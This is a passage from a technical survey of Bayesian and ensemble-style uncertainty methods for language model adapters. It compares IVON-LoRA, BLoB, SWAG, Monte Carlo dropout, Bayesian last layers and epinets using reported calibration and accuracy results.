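| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter, AdamW | 79.5% | 0.187 | 1.74 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 79.2% | 0.082 | 0.55 |
| BLoB, mean only | 80.1% | 0.109 | 0.65 |
| BLoB, ten samples | 78.4% | 0.054 | 0.52 |
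| IVON-LoRA, mean only | 80.8% | 0.133 | 0.80 |
| IVON-LoRA, ten samples | 80.7% | 0.101 | 0.65 |

With ten samples, IVON-LoRA's average ECE is almost twice BLoB's, although Cong and colleagues describe its calibration as comparable to that of the other Bayesian methods. On the small Winogrande set, its NLL of 1.04 was still worse than guessing. Its advantage is accuracy, and nearly all of that comes from the posterior mean, which requires running the model only once. The comparison did not include temperature scaling, which would probably have removed much of the remaining overconfidence.

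The methods were closer on unfamiliar questions. When adapters trained on OpenBookQA were tested on five college-level subjects, the ECE was 0.342 for AdamW and about 0.12 for IVON-LoRA, BLoB and Laplace-LoRA. Accuracy was between 39.6% and 42.4% for all four methods. On the ARC questions, which are closer to the training set, IVON-LoRA was about 1.8 points more accurate than AdamW.

Cong and colleagues also tested generated answers, using Qwen2.5-3B on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. Each method generated 32 solutions per problem, and the most common final answer was scored. The posterior version drew eight solutions from each of four sampled models. Accuracy was 66.9% with AdamW, 68.3% with IVON's mean and 68.7% with the posterior. The posterior's gain over the mean is about five questions out of 1,319, too few to tell from chance. With 512 solutions from 64 sampled models, the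 posterior's lead over AdamW grew to 3.7 points, and that lead depended on the pruning step.

The results on Conala, a set of short Python tasks, were mixed:

| Method | CodeBLEU | Syntax match | Data-flow match | CodeBERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 28.7 | 40.6 | 41.0 | 87.9 |
| IVON-LoRA, mean only | 28.5 | 41.2 | 40.8 | 87.3 |
| IVON-LoRA, posterior | 28.5 | 41.2 | 41.1 | 87.7 |

All four scores compare the generated code with a reference solution, and each differs by less than one point between methods. Cong and colleagues measured the quality of the generated answers but not whether disagreement among sampled models identified the incorrect ones.

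### One noise scale for a finished adapter

If detailed variances contribute little, a single noise scale might be enough, and it wouldn't require retraining. In *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) take an already trained adapter and search for the most noise they can add without degrading its performance too much.

The noise has to have the same size in all the directions the adapter can write to, so the method first factors B by singular value decomposition into U diag(d) Vᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors, and d holds r positive numbers. The method then replaces B with U diag(d) and A with VᵀA, which leaves the product BA unchanged. Each entry in row i of the new A gets Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ/dᵢ. Multiplying by U diag(d) cancels the dᵢ, so the noise in the full weight matrix has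 standard deviation σ in each of the r directions.

The search uses up to five rounds of bisection on 500 training questions to look for the largest σ that changes the NLL by no more than 0.3%. Shi and colleagues prove that this matches a variational objective under mild conditions. As long as σ is below the prior's standard deviation, more noise lowers the divergence from the prior, so for every weight on the divergence term there is some tolerance that gives the same σ. The proof doesn't establish that 0.3% is the tolerance that corresponds to Bayes' rule.

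The choice matters most for an overfitted adapter. If its NLL on the training questions is 0.05, a tolerance of 0.3% allows a rise of only 0.00015, so the search may stop at very little noise even though the adapter is badly overconfident on new questions. Shi and colleagues therefore recommend a larger tolerance for such adapters.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the method lowered an ordinary adapter's average NLL over the six datasets from 0.73 to 0.55, compared with 0.56 for a deep ensemble. Another test started from an adapter trained with BLoB, with BLoB's variances removed. Its NLL was 0.49 without noise and 0.39 with either BLoB's learned variances (one for every entry of A) or the single noise scale. Two other ways of distributing one noise scale over the weights gave nearly the same result. On these datasets, BLoB's benefit seems to come from training the means under noise and from the overall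 amount of noise, and hardly at all from its estimates of which weights are uncertain.

This weakens the case that disagreement between such samples shows what the model learned badly. A single noise scale could still make the samples disagree more on some questions than others, because some answers are more sensitive to small changes in the weights. Shi and colleagues' main comparison left out temperature scaling, which also fits one number and needs only one pass per question.

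The search took about 20 minutes on each dataset when it processed four questions at a time, and 7 to 15 minutes when it processed twelve. Training an adapter took less time than the search on the smallest dataset and much more on the largest, where it took 108 minutes.

### Gaussians from the training trajectory

Stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian (SWAG) also does not change the training objective. Ordinary training computes each gradient on a small random batch, so the weights keep moving after the loss has stopped falling. SWAG keeps the learning rate fairly high at the end of training and saves the weights at regular intervals. It uses the average of the saved weights as the mean of a Gaussian. Half of the covariance comes from the variance of each weight across the saved copies, and the other half from the last K deviations from the average, which capture how weights vary together.

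Emre Onal and colleagues applied SWAG to adapters in 2024 as SWAG-LoRA. The storage is manageable for an adapter. With 6 million weights and K = 20, the mean, variances and deviations take up about 530 megabytes.

In Shen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, SWAG had an NLL of 0.230, compared with 0.288 for ordinary training, 0.219 for IVON and 0.198 for an ensemble of five. SWAG therefore achieved much of the ensemble's improvement with a single training run, but the width of its Gaussian depends on the training setup.

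In the one-weight example, the log posterior has curvature 10, so the correct variance is 0.1. With a step size of 0.01 and gradient noise of variance 50, the weight's variance settles at 0.026, about a quarter of the correct value. Doubling the step size roughly doubles this variance, although the posterior is the same.

### Gradient descent with calibrated noise

Stochastic-gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo corrects this by adding noise of exactly the right size. A Markov chain is a random sequence in which each state depends only on the one before it, and the aim is to build one that visits each region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability. The simplest version is

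θ ← θ + η∇L(θ) + √(2η) ε

where L is the log of the likelihood times the prior, η the step size and ε fresh Gaussian noise. Without the last term, this is ordinary gradient ascent on L. In the one-weight example, the distance from the peak shrinks by a factor of 1 − 10η at each step and the noise adds a variance of 2η. The variance settles where these balance, at 1/(10 − 50η). That is 0.105 for a step size of 0.01 and 0.1005 for 0.001, so the spread approaches the exact posterior variance as the steps get smaller.

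Random batches also add noise, but its variance per step is proportional to η², where η is the step size, while the deliberate noise has variance 2η. The deliberate noise therefore dominates when the steps are small enough. *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (Duffield, Donatella and colleagues, 2024) explains that slowly decreasing the step size removes the error in the long run. Their software library, posteriors, implements these methods.

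Duffield and colleagues' framework adds a temperature 𝒯 that scales the noise. At zero temperature, the sampler becomes ordinary gradient descent, and several runs from different starting points form a deep ensemble. Setting the temperature to the correct value turns the same runs into parallel Markov chains. They recommend this small change to the ensemble recipe, which makes it converge to the posterior. In a toy example whose posterior had several peaks, the ensemble members ended up at the peaks and a single chain rarely crossed between them, while parallel chains covered several peaks and the area around each.

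The guarantee applies only in the limit of long runs. In the earlier two-setting example, the posterior gives θ₁ and θ₂ probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, but if equal numbers of chains start near each, the samples will be split equally until the chains have run long enough to cross between the two settings. Successive points on one chain are also similar, so collecting a usable set of samples takes more steps than ordinary training. The samples take as much storage as an ensemble of the same size.

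Duffield and colleagues also used their library with Llama 3, an open model from Meta, to detect inputs unlike the training data by their epistemic uncertainty. Even where this works, the same uncertainty may not identify wrong answers to ordinary questions, which resemble the data every sampled model was trained on.

### Cold posteriors

Temperature also lies behind an awkward finding about Bayesian neural networks. A tempered posterior raises the usual formula to a power:

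p_T(θ | D) ∝ [ p(D | θ) p(θ) ]^(1/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary posterior. (Duffield and colleagues divide the log posterior by the number of training examples, N, so in their notation the ordinary posterior has a temperature of 1/N.) A posterior with T below 1 is called cold, and it puts more weight on the best-fitting settings. In the two-setting example, the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31 at T = 0.5, and the probability of "yes" rises from 0.62 to 0.68. At T = 0.1 it is 0.89, almost the 0.9 that ordinary training gives.

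If the model and the prior were right, a posterior temperature of T = 1 should give the best predictions on average. In 2020, Florian Wenzel and colleagues reported that deep networks often predicted better at much lower temperatures, and they took this as a sign that something was wrong with the posterior being sampled.

Researchers disagree about why cold posteriors can predict better than the standard Bayesian posterior. The prior may be at fault, since a plain Gaussian on every weight expresses no sensible belief about a network's behavior. Laurence Aitchison argued in 2021 that the problem is the likelihood. Curated datasets keep mainly the examples on which several annotators agreed, so each label reflects several people's judgments, and a cold posterior gives it the corresponding extra weight. The same year, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues ran very long, accurate Markov chains on small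 networks and found little benefit from cooling once they turned off data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of each image. Sampling errors could also favor low temperatures, because a posterior approximation that is too wide in the wrong directions produces poor models, and cooling keeps samples away from them.

That last explanation is plausible for adapters. In Cong and colleagues' experiments, accuracy was 80.1% using the mean of BLoB's posterior and 78.4% when sampling from it. When they cut the variance of IVON-LoRA's posterior to a fifth, average accuracy on the college-level questions rose from 41.8% to 42.9%, and ECE and NLL barely changed. The standard errors on individual subjects were 0.5 to 2 points, so the gain is suggestive at best. IVON-LoRA's pruning has a similar effect to cooling because it stops the noisiest weights from varying.

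## Monte Carlo dropout

A much older way to get many versions of a model is to reuse the random noise that some networks are trained with. Dropout is meant to reduce overfitting. During training, it sets each of a network's units (the numbers that one layer passes to the next) to zero with a fixed probability, the dropout rate. Software usually divides the surviving values by one minus the rate, which keeps their expected sum the same. Each training example gets a new pattern of zeros, called a mask, at every step. After training, the software normally switches dropout off and uses the full network.

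Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on. It runs the same question N times with N random masks and treats the N predictions as those of an ensemble. Suppose the logit for "yes" on a yes-or-no question is the sum of two units' contributions, 3 and −1. The full network has a logit of 2 and gives "yes" a probability of 0.88. With a dropout rate of 0.5, the four possible masks are equally likely, and the surviving contributions double:

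| Units kept | Logit | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 0.98 |
| Only the 3 | 6 | 1.00 |
| Only the −1 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.50 |

The averaged probability is 0.65 and the mutual information is 0.51 bits. The method stores no extra weights and needs no extra training, but each member still needs its own pass.

### The variational argument

The best-known case for reading this spread as uncertainty about the weights comes from Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. Zeroing a unit has the same effect as zeroing the column of the next weight matrix that multiplies it, so each mask turns a trained matrix M into

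W = M diag(z)

where each entry of z is 1 with probability 1 − p and 0 with probability p, the dropout rate. Dropout therefore defines a distribution q over weight matrices, and drawing a mask draws one sample from it.

This q can go into the evidence lower bound like any other. The fit term is the average log-likelihood over random masks. Using one random mask per training example gives an unbiased estimate of it, and dropout training does exactly that. The other term, the divergence from a Gaussian prior, is approximately proportional to the sum of the squared entries of M, which is ordinary weight decay. So a network trained with dropout and weight decay has already been fitting q to a posterior. (Formally, it is the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that puts its distribution on functions.)

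The match holds only if the weight decay has the right strength:

λ = (1 − p) l² / (2Nτ)

Here N is the number of training examples, l sets how tightly the prior concentrates the weights around zero, and τ is 1 for classification. With l = 1 and a dropout rate of 0.1, the weight decay should be 0.00045 for 1,000 examples and 0.0000045 for 100,000. Choosing the weight decay for accuracy therefore implicitly chooses a prior as well.

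Gal and Ghahramani tested the method on ten regression datasets, using networks with 50 hidden units. Its test log-likelihood was better than that of two earlier Bayesian methods on all ten. They also tested a digit classifier on an image of a 1 that they gradually rotated. The outputs of the passes agreed while the digit was nearly upright and scattered widely at the angles where the network started to classify it as a 5. They used 1,000 passes for their plots but found ten gave a reasonable estimate.

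### What sets the size of the spread

The weak point of the argument is that q has no adjustable width. BLoB and IVON learn variances from the data, while here someone chooses the dropout rate in advance. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, worked out the consequences for a network simple enough to solve. It has K units, all with the same weight w, and its output is the sum of the weights that the mask keeps. The targets have mean ȳ. The mean output is wK(1 − p) and its variance is w²Kp(1 − p). Choosing w to minimise the squared error gives an output variance of

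K p (1 − p) ȳ² / (K(1 − p) + p)²

which for large K is close to (ȳ²/K) · p/(1 − p). The number of training examples does not appear in it, and neither does the noise in the data. Doubling the target value quadruples the variance.

They checked this with K = 500 and 3,200 targets averaging 10. The last column, added here for comparison, is the noise variance divided by 3,200, which is the variance of an exact posterior for the mean under a flat prior and a known noise level.

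| Dropout rate | Standard deviation of the noise | Dropout variance, formula | Dropout variance, measured | Exact posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.0003 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.050 | 0.076 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.199 | 0.214 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.199 | 0.249 | 0.031 |

The exact variance differs by a factor of 100 between the two noise levels, and the measured dropout variance by less than 1.4.

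Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved a related result for any architecture and any loss. Duplicating the whole training set doesn't change the dropout distribution, because the training loss is an average over examples and the same weights still minimise it. In the earlier one-weight example, duplicating the nine observations would shrink the exact posterior variance from 0.1 to 0.053. Osband and colleagues call their lemma "somewhat contrived", but it shows that dropout at a fixed rate cannot distinguish a little evidence from a lot.

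One reply is to learn the dropout rate during training, as *Concrete Dropout* (2017) does. In the variational bound, the fit term grows with the number of examples but the divergence from the prior doesn't, so more data push the rate down. Osband and colleagues accept that this improves the approximation in the limit, but point out that nothing guarantees how fast it improves or how close it gets to exact inference.

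Gal and Ghahramani also have some evidence that the dropout rate matters less than the formula implies. In one of their networks, rates of 0.1 and 0.2 gave almost the same uncertainty once training had converged, whereas Verdoja and Kyrki's formula predicts that the variance would more than double. A deeper network can adjust its weights to offset the rate in ways that the one-layer network can't. But Verdoja and Kyrki found that uncertainty clearly depended on the rate in their own multi-layer networks, so deeper networks don't reliably offset it.

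A wrong overall scale would be tolerable if the spread were larger on unfamiliar inputs, since AUROC depends only on ranking. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, fitted small networks to a wavy curve with no training points in the middle of its range. A Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network sampled with Markov chain Monte Carlo both became less certain in the gap. The dropout network's spread stayed about the same everywhere, even in a two-dimensional version where its errors in the gap were large. Combining dropout networks trained from several random seeds did widen the spread in the gap, but that is an ensemble and requires training several networks. Gal and Ghahramani had seen the spread grow beyond the end of their data in one type of network and stay bounded in another, so the behavior seems to depend on details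 of the network.

The ranking can also depend on the dropout rate. *Dropout Prediction Uncertainty Estimation Using Neuron Activation Strength* (2021) compared the uncertainty scores of separately trained models on data that included film ratings, and found that two models' scores agreed less the more their dropout rates differed.

### Models pre-trained without dropout

Monte Carlo dropout assumes that the network was trained with dropout, but many large language models were not. Google, for example, pre-trained its 540-billion-parameter PaLM model without dropout in 2022. The evidence for newer models is often indirect. For example, the released code for the Llama models sets dropout to zero by default, which suggests but doesn't prove that they were pre-trained without it.

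If training never used masks, it never optimized the fit term of the variational bound, and there is no reason for q to resemble a posterior. Nor did training teach the network to tolerate missing units. Suppose two units contribute 10 and −9 to a logit of 1. At a dropout rate of 0.1, 9% of masks keep only the 10 and 9% keep only the −9, and the model becomes almost certain of opposite answers. Dropout training would penalize this heavily, because whichever answer is right, 9% of masks produce a confident mistake. It would favor something like two contributions of 0.5, where every mask gives "yes" a probability between 0.50 and 0.75. A model trained without dropout can have the 10 and −9 contributions on a question it answers correctly. Its passes then disagree because some masks remove only one of the two offsetting units, and the disagreement is little evidence of what the training data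 left open.

Researchers use Monte Carlo dropout even on models shipped with dropout disabled. *Distilling What Matters* (2026), a paper on training one model on another's outputs, turns on every dropout layer for its uncertainty passes and sets the attention dropout rate to 0.1. The stated purpose is to get a signal from such models. This does guarantee that the mutual information isn't zero, but any other kind of noise would too.

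Dropout masks in a transformer also fit the theory badly. The same weight matrix processes every token, so a single sampled setting of the weights would need the same mask at every position, but standard software draws a new mask for each. Attention dropout randomly cuts the links through which the model reads earlier tokens, rather than removing columns of a weight matrix, so the spread partly measures how much an answer changes when parts of the prompt are missing.

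In *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training*, Liu, Benjamin and Zador (2025) used 100 passes at a dropout rate of 0.1 to split the entropy of individual tokens in the usual way, in Gemma, Llama and Phi models. Both the aleatoric and the epistemic part varied greatly from token to token. The epistemic part correlated more with the model's loss on the token than with the entropy of its prediction, while the aleatoric part correlated more with the entropy.

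They wanted to use this split to decide which tokens to train on. Because hundreds of passes per example take too much compute during training, they used the loss as a stand-in for epistemic uncertainty and trained only on the quarter of tokens with the highest loss. This shortcut is sensible in training, where the right token is known, but it doesn't help a user who wants to know whether a new answer is wrong.

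When they raised the dropout rate, the epistemic part rose steadily in every model. They take this as confirmation that the measure behaves as epistemic uncertainty should, since more noise in the parameters should produce more of it. But the result illustrates the objection above equally well, because neither the model nor its training data had changed. The models also differed in how sharply they responded. Llama models have dropout only in attention, while Phi-3.5-mini has it in three places, so the same amount of disagreement doesn't mean the same thing in both.

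The method was tested earlier on machine translation. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) found that disagreement among ten dropout translations detected many hallucinations, but that the log-probability of the original translation, which is computed anyway during generation, detected more.

### A test on 19 transformers

The broadest recent test is *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference* (Caiado and Hahsler, 2026). It covered 19 fine-tuned models with about 4 million to 355 million weights, including versions of BERT and GPT-2, and ran each with 100 dropout masks per question. All the questions were true-or-false, so no model had to generate text. Half came from SQuAD and asked whether an answer to a reading-comprehension question was correct. The other half came from HellaSwag and asked whether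 a sentence was the real continuation of a short scene.

Their abstract reports that 53% of the models suffered severe losses of accuracy, by up to 24 points. The 53% are the ten models that scored higher with dropout off than with a rate of 0.1, by any margin. The five largest losses were:

| Model | Dropout off | Dropout at 0.1 | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, already fine-tuned on SQuAD | 73.5% | 49.7% | 23.8 |
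| ALBERT | 64.0% | 48.9% | 15.1 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 80.0% | 70.0% | 10.0 |
| ELECTRA | 73.5% | 67.3% | 6.2 |
| SpanBERT | 74.5% | 70.1% | 4.4 |

The other five lost 4.4 points or less. The abstract gives 1,000 test questions, but the methods section lists 800 for training and 200 for testing. On 200 questions, 4.4 points is about nine answers. Across all 19 models, average accuracy fell from 65.6% to 64.2%. The losses of the five models in the table add up to more than the total loss across all 19, so some of the others must have been more accurate with the dropout masks on.

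The two models with the worst results fell to about chance, which is 50% because half the statements were true. Their accuracy varied between passes with a standard deviation of 3.1 to 3.4 points, close to the 3.5 that coin flips on 200 questions would produce. Google pre-trained this version of ALBERT without dropout, which fits the explanation above. But RoBERTa was pre-trained with dropout and lost more accuracy, so the explanation can't cover every case. Caiado and Hahsler suspect that specialized fine-tuning makes a model brittle.

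They also conclude that dropout harms memory far more than reasoning. With a dropout rate of 0.6 throughout the network, average accuracy fell from 79.2% to 53.3% on the SQuAD questions but went from 49.2% to 49.7% on HellaSwag. The models were already guessing on HellaSwag without dropout, though, so their accuracy there had no room to fall.

More importantly for uncertainty, Caiado and Hahsler scored each masked pass separately, whereas Monte Carlo dropout averages the passes, and an average is often more accurate than its members. They also didn't measure whether the passes disagreed more on the questions a model got wrong. Their results are a good reason to check accuracy before switching dropout on in a fine-tuned model, but they don't settle whether the disagreement is useful. The largest model they tested also had less than a tenth as many weights as a small current model like Llama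 2 7B.

### Dropout in the adapter

Fine-tuning is a chance to fix the mismatch, because the masks can be on during training. *As If We've Met Before* (2025), which tries to tell whether a language model has seen a particular file, fine-tunes the model before measuring the variation between dropout passes, and uses BLoB and an ensemble as alternatives. The cleanest version confines dropout to the adapter. Common LoRA software applies the mask to the adapter's input:

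h = W₀x + BA(z ∘ x) / (1 − p)

The frozen weights W₀ always receive the full x, as they did in pre-training, and A and B are trained with the masks from the start. Multiplying x by z before A is the same as zeroing columns of A, so Gal and Ghahramani's argument still applies, with q as a distribution over A alone. If training used this kind of dropout anyway, the ensemble members need no extra training.

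The dropout rate still has to be chosen, and the noise may be small. For one row a of A and an input x of 4,096 numbers, the output is Σ aⱼxⱼ, and dropout adds a variance of p/(1 − p) · Σ aⱼ²xⱼ². At a rate of 0.1, the standard deviation of the noise is a third of √(Σ aⱼ²xⱼ²). If all 4,096 terms have the same size and sign, so that the row responds to the input as strongly as possible, the noise is only 0.5% of the output. If the signs are random, as they would be for an input unrelated to the row, the output is typically 64 times smaller and the noise is about a third of it. The absolute size of the noise is the same in both cases, so any extra disagreement on unfamiliar questions has to come from how the rest of the network reacts to the noise.

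Researchers generally set adapter dropout to limit overfitting, often at 0.05 or 0.1, and the variance at 0.1 is about twice that at 0.05. A user could instead tune the test-time rate on held-out questions, as with a temperature. That would correct the overall amount of disagreement on those questions, but any rate other than the training rate would bring back a milder form of the mismatch.

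## Bayesian output layers and small add-on networks

Dropout needs a full pass through the model for every member, and so do adapter ensembles and BLoB. A Bayesian last layer needs only one. The model turns a question into its final features, a vector φ of 4,096 numbers in Llama 2 7B, and the output layer turns these into logits:

z = Θφ

Θ has one row of weights, θ_c, for each possible answer c. The method treats φ as fixed and puts a posterior only on Θ. If θ_c has a Gaussian posterior with mean μ_c and covariance S_c, its logit is Gaussian too:

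z_c ~ N( μ_cᵀφ, φᵀS_cφ )

For example, suppose φ = (1, 2) and the two weights for an answer are uncorrelated, with variances of 0.5 and 0.1. The variance of the logit is then 0.5 × 1² + 0.1 × 2² = 0.9.

With four possible answers, computing the four variances takes about 67 million multiplications, under 1% of the roughly 7 billion that the model needs for each token of the question. After that, each sample requires only four random numbers and a softmax, so a thousand samples take hardly more computation than ten.

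### A variational last layer on an orthogonal adapter

In *Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters*, Xiang, Li and Lu (2026) train the last-layer posterior together with an adapter, using the evidence lower bound from the previous methods. The fit term contains the average of a log-softmax, which has no closed form. They replace it with a bound that does. Writing m_c and v_c for the mean and variance of each logit, the loss on a question with right answer y is at most

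−m_y + ln Σ_c exp( m_c + v_c/2 )

Training therefore needs no sampling, but the bound can be loose. With two options, means of 2 and 0, variances of 1 and the first option right, the bound is 0.63, while the true average loss is 0.24. The bound overstates how much variance adds to the loss, so it favors a posterior that is too narrow. Xiang and colleagues compared the bound with a 50-sample estimate during training. The gap was 8.27 at the start and stayed below 0.35 from step 50 onward, on a total loss of 28 to 51. In most of their readings the bound was slightly below the sampled loss. An upper bound can't be below the true loss, so this must be noise if both values are for the same model. The later gaps are therefore a poor measure of the bound's exact error.

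The adapter also has a different form from ordinary LoRA:

ΔW = UΛVᵀ

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors, as are those of V, and Λ is a small r-by-r matrix. Ordinary adapters tend to use only one or two of their r directions. Stable rank measures this by dividing the sum of ΔW's squared singular values by the largest of them. It is 8 if eight directions have equal strength, but only 1.33 if the singular values are 3, 1, 1 and 1. Xiang and colleagues measured an average of 1.53 for LoRA and 2.86 for the orthogonal version.

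They argue that a last-layer posterior can recognize unfamiliar questions only if the features separate them from familiar ones, and that a collapsed adapter reduces this separation. But the frozen weights W₀ still contribute to the features, so a low-rank update doesn't by itself make the features collapse. They measured the rank of the update, not the distances between features.

After training, an optional Laplace step keeps the learned means and replaces the learned covariances with the inverse curvature at those means. The table gives the reported results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the usual six multiple-choice datasets.

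| Method | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| One orthogonal adapter, no posterior | 0.126 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary training, then Laplace on the last layer | 0.076 | 0.49 |
| BLoB, ten samples | 0.051 | 0.46 |
| One noise scale added to a finished adapter | 0.047 | 0.45 |
| Variational last layer | 0.055 | 0.48 |
| Variational last layer, then Laplace | 0.034 | 0.44 |

The complete method did best, and its accuracy stayed within about a point of ordinary fine-tuning on every dataset, while BLoB lost 3.5 points on the medium Winogrande set. The improvement seems to need both variational training and the Laplace step. Without the Laplace step, the method did slightly worse than BLoB and the single noise scale, and Laplace after ordinary training did worse still. These averages don't quite support Xiang and colleagues' claim that variational training is the main driver of calibration.

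The paper reports Llama 2 7B results on only four of the six datasets. The complete method had a lower average ECE than BLoB (0.055 against 0.066) and was 1.8 points more accurate, but BLoB had the lower NLL on three of the four. On the small Winogrande set, every method used the same orthogonal adapter to isolate the effect of the posterior. ECE was 0.122 with Laplace on all adapter layers, 0.121 with BLoB, 0.083 with the variational last layer, and 0.073 with Laplace added to the variational last layer. ECE also depended somewhat on the prior, rising from 0.083 to 0.091 when its standard deviation was ten times smaller and to 0.106 when it was ten times larger.

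The clearest advantage is speed. Answering the ARC-easy test questions took 12 seconds, compared with 7 seconds for a single orthogonal adapter, 52 for ScalaBL and 89 for BLoB. Memory use was 18.4 gigabytes, compared with 42.8 gigabytes for Laplace on all layers of an ordinary adapter.

The comparison leaves out temperature scaling, which also needs no extra passes. Samplawski and colleagues found it competitive with BLoB on OpenBookQA for Qwen3 models of several sizes. Their software supports Bayesian last layers, but they did not test any.

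### When the features are wrong

The variance φᵀS_cφ depends on the question only through φ. If two questions produce the same features, a last-layer posterior gives them the same variance, even if the model has misinterpreted one of them.

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions using a single feature φ, whose weight has a prior variance of 1. It was trained on 1,000 questions with φ = 1 and gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on all of them. Each question contributes a curvature of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the posterior variance is 1/(1 + 90), or about 0.011. For a new question with φ = 1, the logit has a standard deviation of only about 0.1, and nearly every sample gives "yes" a probability between 0.88 and 0.92. If that question is about an unfamiliar drug, and the network produces φ = 1 because the name resembles a familiar one, the samples will still agree, even though the answer may be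 wrong. They would disagree only on a question with unusual features, such as φ = 10, where the variance of the logit would be 1.1.

Methods that vary the adapter can change φ itself, so they can disagree on questions where a last-layer posterior can't. They still share W₀ and its mistakes, so this is a difference of degree. Yang and colleagues found that almost all of the logit uncertainty in Laplace-LoRA came from earlier layers, which suggests that the difference can be large. When Xiang and colleagues added noise with a single scale to the last layer of a finished adapter, average ECE was 0.070, compared with 0.047 when they added it to all the adapted layers. The NLLs were closer, at 0.47 and 0.45.

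Their results on unfamiliar subjects are more encouraging. After fine-tuning on OpenBookQA, an ordinary adapter had an ECE of 0.287 on college chemistry and 0.370 on college physics. The complete last-layer method had 0.103 and 0.111, slightly better than Laplace on all the layers of an ordinary adapter (0.117 and 0.130). So a last-layer posterior can lower a model's confidence on a subject it handles badly. But accuracy was only about 49%, and Xiang and colleagues did not report AUROC, so we don't know whether confidence fell more on wrong answers than on right ones.

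### An output layer for the whole vocabulary

The method needs little memory for multiple-choice questions because Θ has only a few rows. For open text, Θ needs one row for each token in the vocabulary. With Llama 2's 32,000 tokens, storing a full covariance matrix for each row would take about 2.1 terabytes at four bytes per number, 150 times the size of the model.

Ignoring correlations between weights leaves one variance to store for each entry of Θ, or about 0.5 gigabytes in total. Computing the variances of all 32,000 logits then takes 131 million multiplications per token, about 2% of a forward pass. Sharing one covariance matrix across all tokens takes only 67 megabytes, but it gives every logit at a given position the same variance.

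Logit variance also has a larger effect when the vocabulary is large. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.9 and thousands of others share the remaining 0.1. If every logit gets independent noise with variance v, the total weight of the many small tokens grows by a factor of about exp(v/2), while the top token's weight is as likely to fall as to rise. With v = 4, the factor is 7.4 and the top token's typical probability drops from 0.9 to 0.55. The same variance would have much less effect on a question with two options, so a noise level fitted on multiple-choice questions may not suit open text.

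The samples also take little extra compute only as long as they share the same text. Once one sampled output layer produces a different token, the later features differ for that sample, and it needs its own passes through the whole model.

### Epinets

An epinet is a small extra network that imitates an ensemble. Osband, Asghari and colleagues (2022) added one to BERT in *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*. Its inputs are the model's final features φ and a random vector z, called the epistemic index, which plays the role of a member's number. For a given question x, the combined logits are

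f(x, z) = μ(x) + [ h(φ, z) + λh₀(φ, z) ]ᵀ z

Here μ(x) is the model's ordinary output, h is a trained network with two layers of 50 units, and h₀ is a similar network with fixed random weights. The constant λ sets how much h₀ contributes. Each value of z gives a different set of logits, and the spread across values of z is the uncertainty estimate.

The random network h₀ makes predictions differ across values of z, and training removes the differences where there is data. At each step, the algorithm draws ten values of z and trains h to predict the right answers under all of them. Suppose h₀ shifts the logit of "yes" by +0.8 for one value of z and −0.8 for another. On questions like those in the training set, h learns shifts of −0.8 and +0.8, so the two predictions agree. On an unfamiliar question, h₀ might produce shifts of ±1.5 while h cancels only 0.5 of each, so the two logits still differ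 by 2.

Osband and colleagues do not require the disagreement between predictions for different values of z to follow Bayes' rule, and they judge it by how useful it is. Each extra value of z needs only a pass through the small epinet, because the base model runs once. However, the epinet doesn't change the base model's features, so it has the same blind spot as a Bayesian last layer.

### Choosing what to label

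Osband and colleagues used the epinet to decide which examples to label. At each step, their algorithm scored 40 unlabeled examples by disagreement and trained on the labels of the four that scored highest. On eight language classification tasks, BERT trained this way needed about half as many labels as a carefully tuned baseline to reach the same performance. Two measures of disagreement, mutual information and the variance of the predicted probabilities, worked about equally well.

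Choosing training examples by the entropy of the model's prediction, which also picks out ambiguous examples, did worse, and on one task it never caught up with the baseline. An epinet with randomly chosen examples did much worse than one with prioritized examples, so the benefit came mainly from the selection. Ensembles and dropout also reduced the number of labels needed but took much more computation. *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages* (2025) also uses an epinet on BERT to choose training examples, for languages with little data.

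The same idea can be used to choose which answers people should compare. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) fitted a reward model to feedback as it arrived. Its best method used an epistemic neural network to estimate uncertainty and sampled each of the two answers according to its estimated probability of being the best.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) scaled this up in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, using a reward model built on Gemma, an open Google model with 9 billion weights. They put 100 small networks on its final features, each paired with a fixed random network. For each prompt, the language model wrote 16 answers, giving 120 possible pairs. The algorithm asked which answer was better in the pair whose predicted preference varied most across the 100 networks.

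With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the paper's method matched standard training on 200,000. But the standard method collected all its comparisons first, while the paper's method updated both models as the answers came in, and this difference alone brought a large improvement. A reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the raters. The paper's headline figure of a 1,000-fold gain at a million comparisons comes from extending fitted curves far beyond the data.

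These results show that disagreement over shared features helps decide what to learn next. Neither group tested whether it can identify a finished language model's wrong answers, which is a different task. A reward model also avoids the vocabulary problem, since it outputs one number. Asghari and colleagues list modeling uncertainty deeper in the reward model as future work.

### Small draft models as a stand-in posterior

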